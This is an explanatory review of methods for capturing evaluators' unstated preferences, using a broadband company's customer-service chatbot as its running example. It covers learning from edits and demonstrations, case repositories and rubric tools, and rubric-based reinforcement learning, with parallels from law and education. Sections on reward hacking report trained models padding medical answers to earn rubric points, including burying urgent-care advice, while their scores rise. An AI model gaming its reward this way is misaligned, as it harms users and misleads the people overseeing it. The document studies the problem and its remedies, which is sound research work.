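Many people who can't describe a good reply correct bad ones all day as part of their work. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE for learning from these corrections, and a program called CIPHER that puts it into practice. CIPHER works in a loop:

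1. A document arrives, and CIPHER finds up to five similar documents from the past.
2. It retrieves the preferences it inferred for them and has a language model merge these into one description, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. The language model writes a summary or an email that follows the description.
4. The user edits the result. If the changes are very small, CIPHER keeps the description. Otherwise, the language model writes a new one that would explain the edits.
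5. CIPHER stores the description with the document for next time.

The researchers measured the user's editing effort by counting the words and word fragments she inserted, deleted or replaced. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced that effort by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. A system that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

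The most useful result for the broadband company is that two simpler programs, which inferred a single preference for everything, caused more editing on the summaries than the system that learned nothing. The user's preferences depended on the type of document (bullet points for an encyclopedia entry, playful storytelling for a news article), and the programs weren't given the type. A company that reduced its reviewer's edits to one house style could likewise end up with replies that suit neither the customers with routine problems nor those whose engineer never came.

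But the "user" in this experiment was GPT-4, following preferences that the researchers had already written down, so the test was easy in the same way as most of Yoshida and colleagues' tests were. The tests with people were small. Seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing program in 11 of 15 comparisons. Three other people edited summaries, and they changed about twice as much in CIPHER's summaries as in summaries written with the true preference. Like GPT-4, these three had been told what to prefer.

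CIPHER treats an unedited reply as a sign that it inferred the preference correctly, but a busy reviewer may accept a mediocre reply because fixing it isn't worth the effort. On the other hand, an edit can contain the missing context. If the reviewer replaces "thank you for your patience" with "I'm sorry nobody came on Tuesday", she has told the company about the missed visit without anyone asking her for a reason.

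### Learning from a few demonstrations

The evaluator can also write the whole reply. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained models on fewer than ten examples of a person's writing with a method called DITTO. DITTO first trains the model briefly to imitate the examples. The model then writes its own attempts at the same tasks, and the method assumes that the person's version is better than every attempt and that later attempts are better than earlier ones. These comparisons turn a handful of examples into a large set of preference labels, which are used to train the model with direct preference optimisation.

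Sixteen people, many of them doctoral students used to working with language models, each supplied four emails. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, and they often changed nearly half of it. They later compared new emails from five systems without knowing which system had written each one. Each system took part in 128 comparisons.

| System | How it learned what the person wanted | Comparisons won |
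|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Training on the four emails and its own attempts | 69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Training on the four emails alone | 55% |
| GPT-4 with examples | Reading the four emails | 52% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | Reading a prompt the person wrote and refined | 47% |
| GPT-4 alone | No information | 27% |

Shaikh and colleagues take this as evidence that people struggle to put their preferences into prompts. The fairest test of that claim is to compare the two versions of GPT-4 that differ only in what the person gave them. The version given examples won 66 comparisons and the version given instructions won 60, a difference that could easily be chance. So most of DITTO's advantage over written instructions seems to come from how it trained on the examples, and these people's instructions were nearly as useful to GPT-4 as their emails.

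They also report that demonstrations needed about a tenth as many examples as choices between pairs. The saving in time will be smaller, since writing an email takes far longer than choosing between two.

DITTO's central assumption fails for people who can recognise good work but not produce it, which is the group for whom Christiano and colleagues used preference labels. The broadband reviewer probably writes decent replies, so demonstrations would suit her. They would work less well for a customer who can recognise a clumsy apology but may not be able to write a good one.

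### Collecting cases instead of rules

Courts have long settled cases without first agreeing on a general rule. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang proposed in 2023 that people and AI systems could also base a decision on a community's past decisions in similar cases. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build the collection of cases, using requests for legal advice as an example.

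They started with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five types of response, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, were acceptable for these questions and what that depended on. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, the experts named facts such as where the company operates, whether children play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question by varying one of these facts. Finally, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of response was for each version.

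The experts had to say what they would want to know about a person asking an AI system for legal advice, without having to write a rule for when the system may give it. This is a good way to bring out hidden context. However, Feng and colleagues present it as a proposal and do not test whether a system that consults the cases behaves better.

GPT-4's variations also changed more than they were supposed to. The original question asked what the company's legal strategy should include. All three variations were meant to change only what the advertisers did with data, but they also asked specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and consent. If people rated a variation differently from the original, nobody could tell whether the advertisers' conduct or the narrower question was the cause.

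*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since begun working with the same team, explains why cases might succeed where principles fail. People can agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on the principle behind it or what its words mean. Two supervisors at the broadband company might disagree about what "acknowledge" means and still quickly agree on which of two replies to send. The difficulty is deciding which earlier case the next customer's most resembles. A missed visit and a late visit are alike in some ways, but the earlier cases don't settle whether they are alike in the way that matters.

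### Help with writing the rubric

A company may still want a written rubric, if only so that people can debate it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives feedback on the rubric itself. The user drafts criteria and describes what each score means. GPT-4.1 then grades the draft on whether its criteria fit the task, its levels are distinct and its language is descriptive. The user can ask why the draft got a certain score, why it didn't get a higher one, and what a better version would look like. She can then apply the rubric to a piece of writing, see where the scores look wrong and revise the rubric.

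In an experiment with 36 people, those who used the full tool wrote rubrics that scored an average of 86 out of 100, compared with 80 for people who got only scores and 78 for people who got only general comments. But GPT-4.1 scored the rubrics by the same standard that the tool explained to its users, and those users could adopt a complete rubric that GPT-4.1 had written to meet that standard. GPT-4.1's essay scores agreed well with those of two English tutors, but nobody checked its rubric scores this way or tested whether a rubric matched its author's own verdicts. A clear rubric for courtesy with well-defined levels could score very highly even if it never mentioned missed visits.

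A smaller study with six people is more relevant to unstated criteria. Participants wrote a rubric, used it immediately and revised it about twice on average. One saw from the results that his criterion for organisation was also measuring grammar, so he narrowed it. Another said that grading with a new rubric straight away helped him spot its flaws, which fits what earlier studies found about criteria drift. But he also found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time, and said it felt like his brain was "splitting in two". Bai and colleagues had intended the two tasks to inform each other, but perhaps people would do them better on different days.

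### An interview about two customers

The broadband company can combine several of these ideas in an interview that never asks its reviewer for a general criterion. The interviewer shows her the same reply twice, with customer accounts that differ in one fact, and each time asks only whether she would send it. If her verdict changes, the fact probably matters, and the interviewer asks only about that change. The results below are invented, for the reply that thanks the customer for her patience and offers Thursday.

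| What the account shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two earlier reports; the engineer never came | Reject |
| One earlier report; the engineer never came | Reject |
| Two earlier reports; the engineer came on time | Approve |

The number of reports made no difference to her decision, but whether the engineer came did. The interviewer therefore asks only about the visit. He puts the first and third accounts side by side and says, "You would send this to one of these customers and not the other. What does the other one need?" She answers that someone would normally have phoned her by now. Nobody had thought to include phone calls, so the company makes a fourth account in which the engineer never came but a member of staff has called to apologise. If she approves the reply for that customer, the company learns that a missed visit matters until someone has phoned, and that the chatbot needs the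 call log as well as the record of visits.

Some of the reviewer's verdicts will change by chance. If her verdicts differ 10% of the time when she sees an identical reply and account twice, then about one in ten pairs with an irrelevant difference will also produce a change. The company can measure this rate by including a few identical pairs, and it should repeat any pair that produced a change before asking her about it. If the difference is irrelevant, the verdict has only about a 5% chance of changing in the same direction again.

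Changing one fact at a time can also miss a fact that matters. Suppose the customer's account also says that her medical alarm depends on the line, and the reviewer would reject the reply for that reason alone. She would still reject it if the missed visit were removed, and the company would wrongly conclude that missed visits don't matter. The company should also start from an account for which the reviewer approves the reply and add one fact at a time. With six yes-or-no facts, this takes seven accounts, while testing every combination would take 64. The seven-account test will still miss facts that matter only in combination, so the company might also test a few combinations that its staff consider likely.

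This method takes a moderate amount of time. If a verdict takes one minute and a conversation about it takes three, judging twelve pairs takes 24 minutes, repeating the four pairs that produced a change takes 8, and discussing those four takes 12, for a total of 44 minutes. Asking for a reason after each of the first 24 verdicts would take 96 minutes, and most of the reasons would concern facts that had made no difference.

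The bigger danger is that the interview gives her an objection she didn't already have. If she sees two accounts side by side that differ only in a missed visit, she can guess what the interviewer is interested in and may object to the reply because she thinks she should. The company should therefore keep the accounts apart in her ordinary queue and show them together only after she has judged both. It should also leave the suspected fact out of its question and ask "What does the other one need?", so that she can bring up the missed visit herself. Asking "Is it because the engineer didn't come?" would encourage her to agree.

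The wording of the verdict question also matters, and it has to stay the same throughout. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that similar-looking questions can give an evaluator different jobs. "Does this reply fit company policy?" asks the reviewer to judge as her managers would, so they can overrule her when they disagree. "Would most customers find this reply cold?" asks for evidence about other people, and a survey of customers could prove her wrong. "Should the chatbot be allowed to send this?" gives her part of the decision. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding which job the evaluators have for each one. A reviewer who cannot explain a rejection may be unsure whether she should speak for the company, the customer or herself.

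### Matching the method to the silence

The interview also helps show which of the four explanations for the reviewer's silence is right. If her verdict changes with the missed visit and she immediately says why, she knew all along and nobody had asked her properly. In that case, the easiest remedy is to store the context with every label. The company should save the account as it looked when she judged the reply, because by next week it may show a completed visit. It should also record the exact question she answered and add an optional box where she can note what information the chatbot should have had about the customer.

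Her verdict may instead change reliably while the reason she gives, such as the length of the reply, applies equally to both accounts. She is then probably unaware of what influenced her. The company should trust the experimental result over her explanation and test smaller changes until it finds the one that changes her verdict.

If she had no criterion until she saw the replies, her verdicts will shift during the interview and then settle. The repeated replies that test her consistency can also reveal this shift, and ten for every 200 new replies would add only 5% to her work. If she approved a reply on Monday and has rejected it each time since, she has probably formed a new criterion, but if she alternates between approving and rejecting it, she probably has no firm view of it. The company can train only on the verdicts she gave after her criterion settled.

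The hardest case is when a reviewer judges consistently and for a reason, but her colleagues reach different verdicts when they apply her written criterion. The company should keep the pairs of cases that changed her verdict, along with her edits, and give them to colleagues and the chatbot with the criterion. When a new customer's situation doesn't closely resemble any stored case, the chatbot should pass its reply to the reviewer before sending it, and the company should add her decision to the stored cases.

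## What is lost when models are trained on written criteria?

Once the broadband company has interviewed its reviewer, it will have a better rubric and may want to use it to train its chatbot. This is riskier than using the rubric only for grading. If the rubric leaves something out, some bad replies get good marks, and a chatbot trained on those marks can learn to write more replies like them.

### From a rubric to a reward

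Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic method. Each prompt gets its own rubric. In one example, the prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending a dose of about 150 milliequivalents, four for explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first, and a few for lesser details. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of available points it earns:

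$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Under the broadband company's ten-point rubric, a reply that is correct and gives a next step but is curt would lose the three points for courtesy and score 0.7.

In this case, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model never receives the rubric, but over thousands of prompts it learns to write answers that satisfy such criteria.

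Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 others. To set the rubric rewards in this comparison, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up points.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall impression | 23.9% |
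| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |

This test favours rubrics, because it also grades answers against written criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main tests, so a model that had learned what that judge scores highly would also have done well. But on GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam that needs no rubric, the rubric-trained model still scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's single overall rating of each answer.

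### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with an alternative not covered above, a reward model trained on people's choices. The researchers had a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests and score pairs of replies against the lists. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer the higher-scoring reply. For comparison, they used Skywork, a leading reward model, to choose the better reply.

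| Test | Before training | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench: meets every stated constraint | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench: share of requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard: wins in general conversation | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval: wins in general conversation | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Training with checklists worked best on tests that resemble checklists. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better reply overall, training with the Skywork reward model worked much better. Checklists make sense for a company that wants its chatbot to follow detailed instructions, but they may be a poor choice for one that wants replies people like.

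Skywork was also better than checklists at predicting which of two replies people prefer, with 90% accuracy against 81% on a set of difficult conversations. But training on Skywork's choices lowered the model's score on FollowBench, while training on the checklists raised it. So although Spangher and colleagues found that directly trained models predict judgements better than written criteria do, this doesn't show which makes the better reward.

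In early experiments, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. The researchers therefore added to every checklist a criterion that the reply should address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material, in a manner that suits the context. Even with this written criterion, the judge must decide what counts as excess and what suits the context.

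### Does it matter who writes the rubric?

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the doctors' rubrics and the best model-written ones produced similar results, and the one-point difference may be noise. But the model needed a reference answer to write rubrics that good. Without one, it had to infer what a good answer should contain.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger difference between human rubrics and models' own when models used them to judge replies. People wrote rubrics for 1,147 requests without seeing the two replies to each. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the same reply as people 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with the human one. Across seven models, human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its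 own full list.

In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the reply to ask for the rate. The machine-written rubric was based on the arithmetic, so a reply that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

These figures exaggerate the difference in ordinary use because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer or better presented. The study also tested judging, not training. But it is good evidence that people can write down many requirements that a request leaves unstated, if they are asked to think about them.

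In a smaller study, *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated machine-written rubrics for AI agents' tasks slightly below expert-written ones, at 4.1 against 4.5 out of 5 for completeness. The machine-written rubrics sometimes omitted unusual cases, such as a website that asks the agent to prove it is human. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap by generating several rubrics, keeping the one that best separates sample answers, and adding criteria for faults it missed. Scores from the resulting rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's scores did.

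### Why an omission can grow

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed the effect of omissions mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several things, the system's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. They prove that if the system optimises until it can improve no further, it drives everything the objective leaves out to its lowest possible level, because this frees resources for what the objective includes.

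Suppose each of the broadband company's replies is 100 words long, with $d$ words giving details of the next appointment and $m$ words acknowledging the missed visit. The first few words on each subject matter most, so the value to the customer is $\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{m}$. The rubric counts only the appointment details.

| Words on the appointment | Words on the missed visit | Rubric score | Value to the customer |
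|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Training helps at first because the early replies said too little about the appointment. After the halfway point it makes the replies worse, and the final ones are worse than the first. The rubric score rises throughout, so the company cannot tell from it when to stop.

The result depends on the trade-off between details and acknowledgement. If replies could grow, the chatbot could add details without shortening the acknowledgement, though customers would need longer to read them, and the rubric leaves out reading time too. If good details and a good acknowledgement usually came together, improving one might improve the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either keeping the omitted things as they are, which is hard when nobody has listed them, or letting people revise the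 objective as the system changes.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in models trained to answer medical and science questions. They first separated it from a simpler problem, that an LLM judge may misapply the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, three stronger models all judged unmet many of the medical criteria it newly marked as met, and the share of such cases rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, so some of their gains on HealthBench may have come from the judge's mistakes.

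Training with a better judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The three stronger models compared medical answers from before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for concision, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

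This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader.

This pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, but the evidence has gaps. Language models made all the judgements, the researchers ran each version of the training only once, and they did not change the rubrics' balance to see whether the decline would stop.

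*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care.

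The cause was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. With a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missing diagnosis by adding minor items, such as reminders to drink water.

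Their alternative groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and a model meets the hard one 20% of the time and the two easier ones 90% and 50% of the time. Under a weighted sum, raising the 50% to 90% adds 0.13 to the expected reward, and so does raising the hard one from 20% to 60%. With grouping, if the criteria are independent, the first change adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.07 and the second adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, so improving on the hard criterion now earns more reward.

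Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, while making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. Adding up the points therefore caused part of the loss. But most of the loss remained. The best version, which also cancelled a group's credit when an answer had a fault such as delaying urgent care, reached only 36.8, compared with the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers found that answers still earned reward for material nobody had asked for.

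Training on rubrics worked well for creative and practical writing. The equivalent score rose by 16 points, and two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that the model worked new material into the text instead of tacking it on.

Other papers try to repair the rubrics or make them harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step. Every 20 steps, it also has a stronger judge grade the model's answers against the same criteria. This can reveal when the training judge gives undeserved credit, but not when a criterion is missing, because both judges use the same list.

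Revising written criteria to fix one fault can introduce another. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), rubrics for scientific writing initially gave expert human writers an average of 3.4 and a language model 7.6. The researchers had a second model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts scored 5.0 and the first model 2.7. This produced the intended ranking, but the new rubrics also rewarded any section that read like a miniature paper.

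### Rules and standards in law

Lawmakers face a similar choice between writing criteria down and leaving them to judgement. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned a cinema manager's conviction for showing the French film *Les Amants*. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the state could ban only hard-core pornography, which he might never manage to define. "But I know it when I see it," he added, and this film was not it. His opinion gave other cinema managers little idea of what they could show. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Court adopted a three-part written test, but jurors using it must still apply "contemporary community standards".

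Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains when a rule is worth the work it takes and when a standard is. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, decides in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, leaves part of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to find the answers in advance, while standards take more work to use because drivers, police and courts must find the answer each time. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often, and standards for those that are rare or vary a lot.

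For the broadband company, this would mean writing a rule for confirming appointments, which the chatbot does thousands of times a month, and leaving the rare customer whose medical alarm depends on the line to a person's judgement. Kaplow also points out that rules can be complex, since a lawmaker can write as many exceptions as she is willing to work out. But he assumes that a lawmaker can work out what a rule should say if she puts in enough effort. A reviewer who can't say what makes an apology decent may be no closer to a rule after another week of trying.

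People can apply the same written rule differently. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho reports a randomised trial with food-safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county, who all used the same health code. For over four months, half of the inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. The pairs disagreed 60% of the time. The department used these disagreements to find the difficult parts of the code and write guidance on them in weekly meetings.

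Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17% to 19% more violations, and it appeared to make them more consistent with one another. The trial can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the new guidance, and more consistent inspectors aren't necessarily more accurate. Still, a company whose reviewers share a rubric could copy the method cheaply by having two reviewers grade the same replies separately and then discuss only those they graded differently.

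### What an unstated standard can hide

A biased judge might also say "I know it when I see it." In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. People tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the male applicant had. They could sincerely believe they were choosing on merit, because they had adjusted their idea of merit to suit the man. When people committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

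This is a strong argument for settling criteria early, but the research on criteria drift supports letting evaluators revise them as they grade. A company can do both by letting its reviewers revise the rubric on one batch of cases, with customers' names and other irrelevant details hidden, and then keeping it unchanged for the next batch.

Written criteria have other advantages. A customer who thinks a chatbot treated her unfairly can dispute a line in the rubric or how the company applied it. She can't do that with a reward model's score, which is a single number from a network with billions of parameters. Rubrics can also cover more than the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise false steps in the reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss.

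An omission is also easier to correct in a rubric than in a reward model. If a rubric leaves out missed visits, the company can add a line the same day somebody notices, but to correct a reward model it has to collect new labels and train the model again.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI write down

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, in which it says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to setting strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, that violations of them are easier to spot, and that users have a harder time talking the model out of them. It therefore keeps a short list of "hard constraints", such as never helping to create biological weapons, that Claude must follow whatever the argument for an exception. For most other decisions, Anthropic explains the considerations and leaves Claude to weigh them.

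Anthropic warns that a model trained to follow a rule may also learn a broader lesson from it. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional subjects, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. It might then behave that way in situations the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not an experimental result.

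The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking instructions by authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override its root-level rules. Instructions from OpenAI, those businesses and users rank below these rules, and guidelines that a model can set aside when the context calls for it rank last. Under the Model Spec, models should also consider the intent behind an instruction, not only its wording. Many sections include sample requests with a better and a worse reply, which can show things about tone that are hard to describe in a rule.

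Anthropic and OpenAI both use firm rules for a few serious dangers and leave much of the rest to judgement, which Anthropic guides mainly with reasons and OpenAI more with examples. Kaplow's account of cost and frequency doesn't fully explain this, since requests for help with biological weapons are rare. A rule is worth having for these requests because a single mistake could be catastrophic and people will try to argue the model into making one.

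Anyone can read these documents and object to them. But they don't reveal exactly how the companies grade answers in training, so readers can more easily check what a model is supposed to do than what its training rewarded.

### When to keep a human marker

Schools have long used written criteria to judge work whose quality is hard to define. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that marks practice answers for the final school exams in New South Wales, Australia, and is not intended for awarding the final qualification. It writes a rubric for each question using the official syllabus, marking principles and a glossary. An answer to an "explain" question, for example, must connect causes with effects. In a preliminary evaluation, the system's marks were comparable to those of human tutors. But Xu and colleagues observe that experienced teachers form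 a view of an answer's coherence and reasoning before they turn to the formal criteria.

Human markers aren't a perfect standard. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that markers with detailed rubrics disagree with one another and with their own earlier marks. In 2018 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated how often candidates received the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them. The figure was 96% for one mathematics qualification but 52% for one in English language and literature. Evidently, a written mark scheme leaves markers much more to judge in an essay than in a calculation.

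Some schools assess essays by comparative judgement instead of mark schemes. Teachers see two essays and choose the better one, and a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model turns many of these choices into a scale. Teachers can therefore use knowledge they can't state, but a student whose essay came near the bottom doesn't learn why and has no criterion to dispute.

A third option is to have an AI system apply the rubric and a person make the final decision. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a university economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each rubric item, the system highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. It left the final comments and scores blank, so the teaching assistants had to accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Students whose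 teaching assistants had this help wrote better revisions than students who received ordinary comments, by enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. The two groups did equally well on a later test of what they had learned.

The rubrics in this course mainly tested students' understanding of economic ideas, such as who bears the burden of a tax, rather than their writing. The trial also had no group that received unchecked AI comments, so it can't show how much the assistants' decisions added. It does suggest that AI help with the written criteria can improve feedback while a person stays in charge.

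Whether a person should make the final decision depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong mark on a final exam could lose a student a university place, while a wrong mark on a practice essay does little harm and she can ask a teacher about it. Human marking is also more valuable when the criteria leave more out, as they do for essays. In final exams with such criteria, a person should be able to depart from the rubric but should have to record why, so that a student can appeal and the exam board can spot a missing criterion or a biased marker.

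Schools that can't afford to have people mark every essay usually give them the borderline ones. This makes sense if the main worry is that the machine has misapplied the rubric, but faults the rubric doesn't cover are more likely to show up in essays with top marks, because a student who has learned to satisfy every criterion without making an argument will score well. If 5% of top-scoring essays had this fault, a teacher who read 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. She should give her own mark before she sees the machine's. The broadband company can run the same check while it trains its chatbot, by asking the reviewer which of the highest-scoring replies she wouldn't send.
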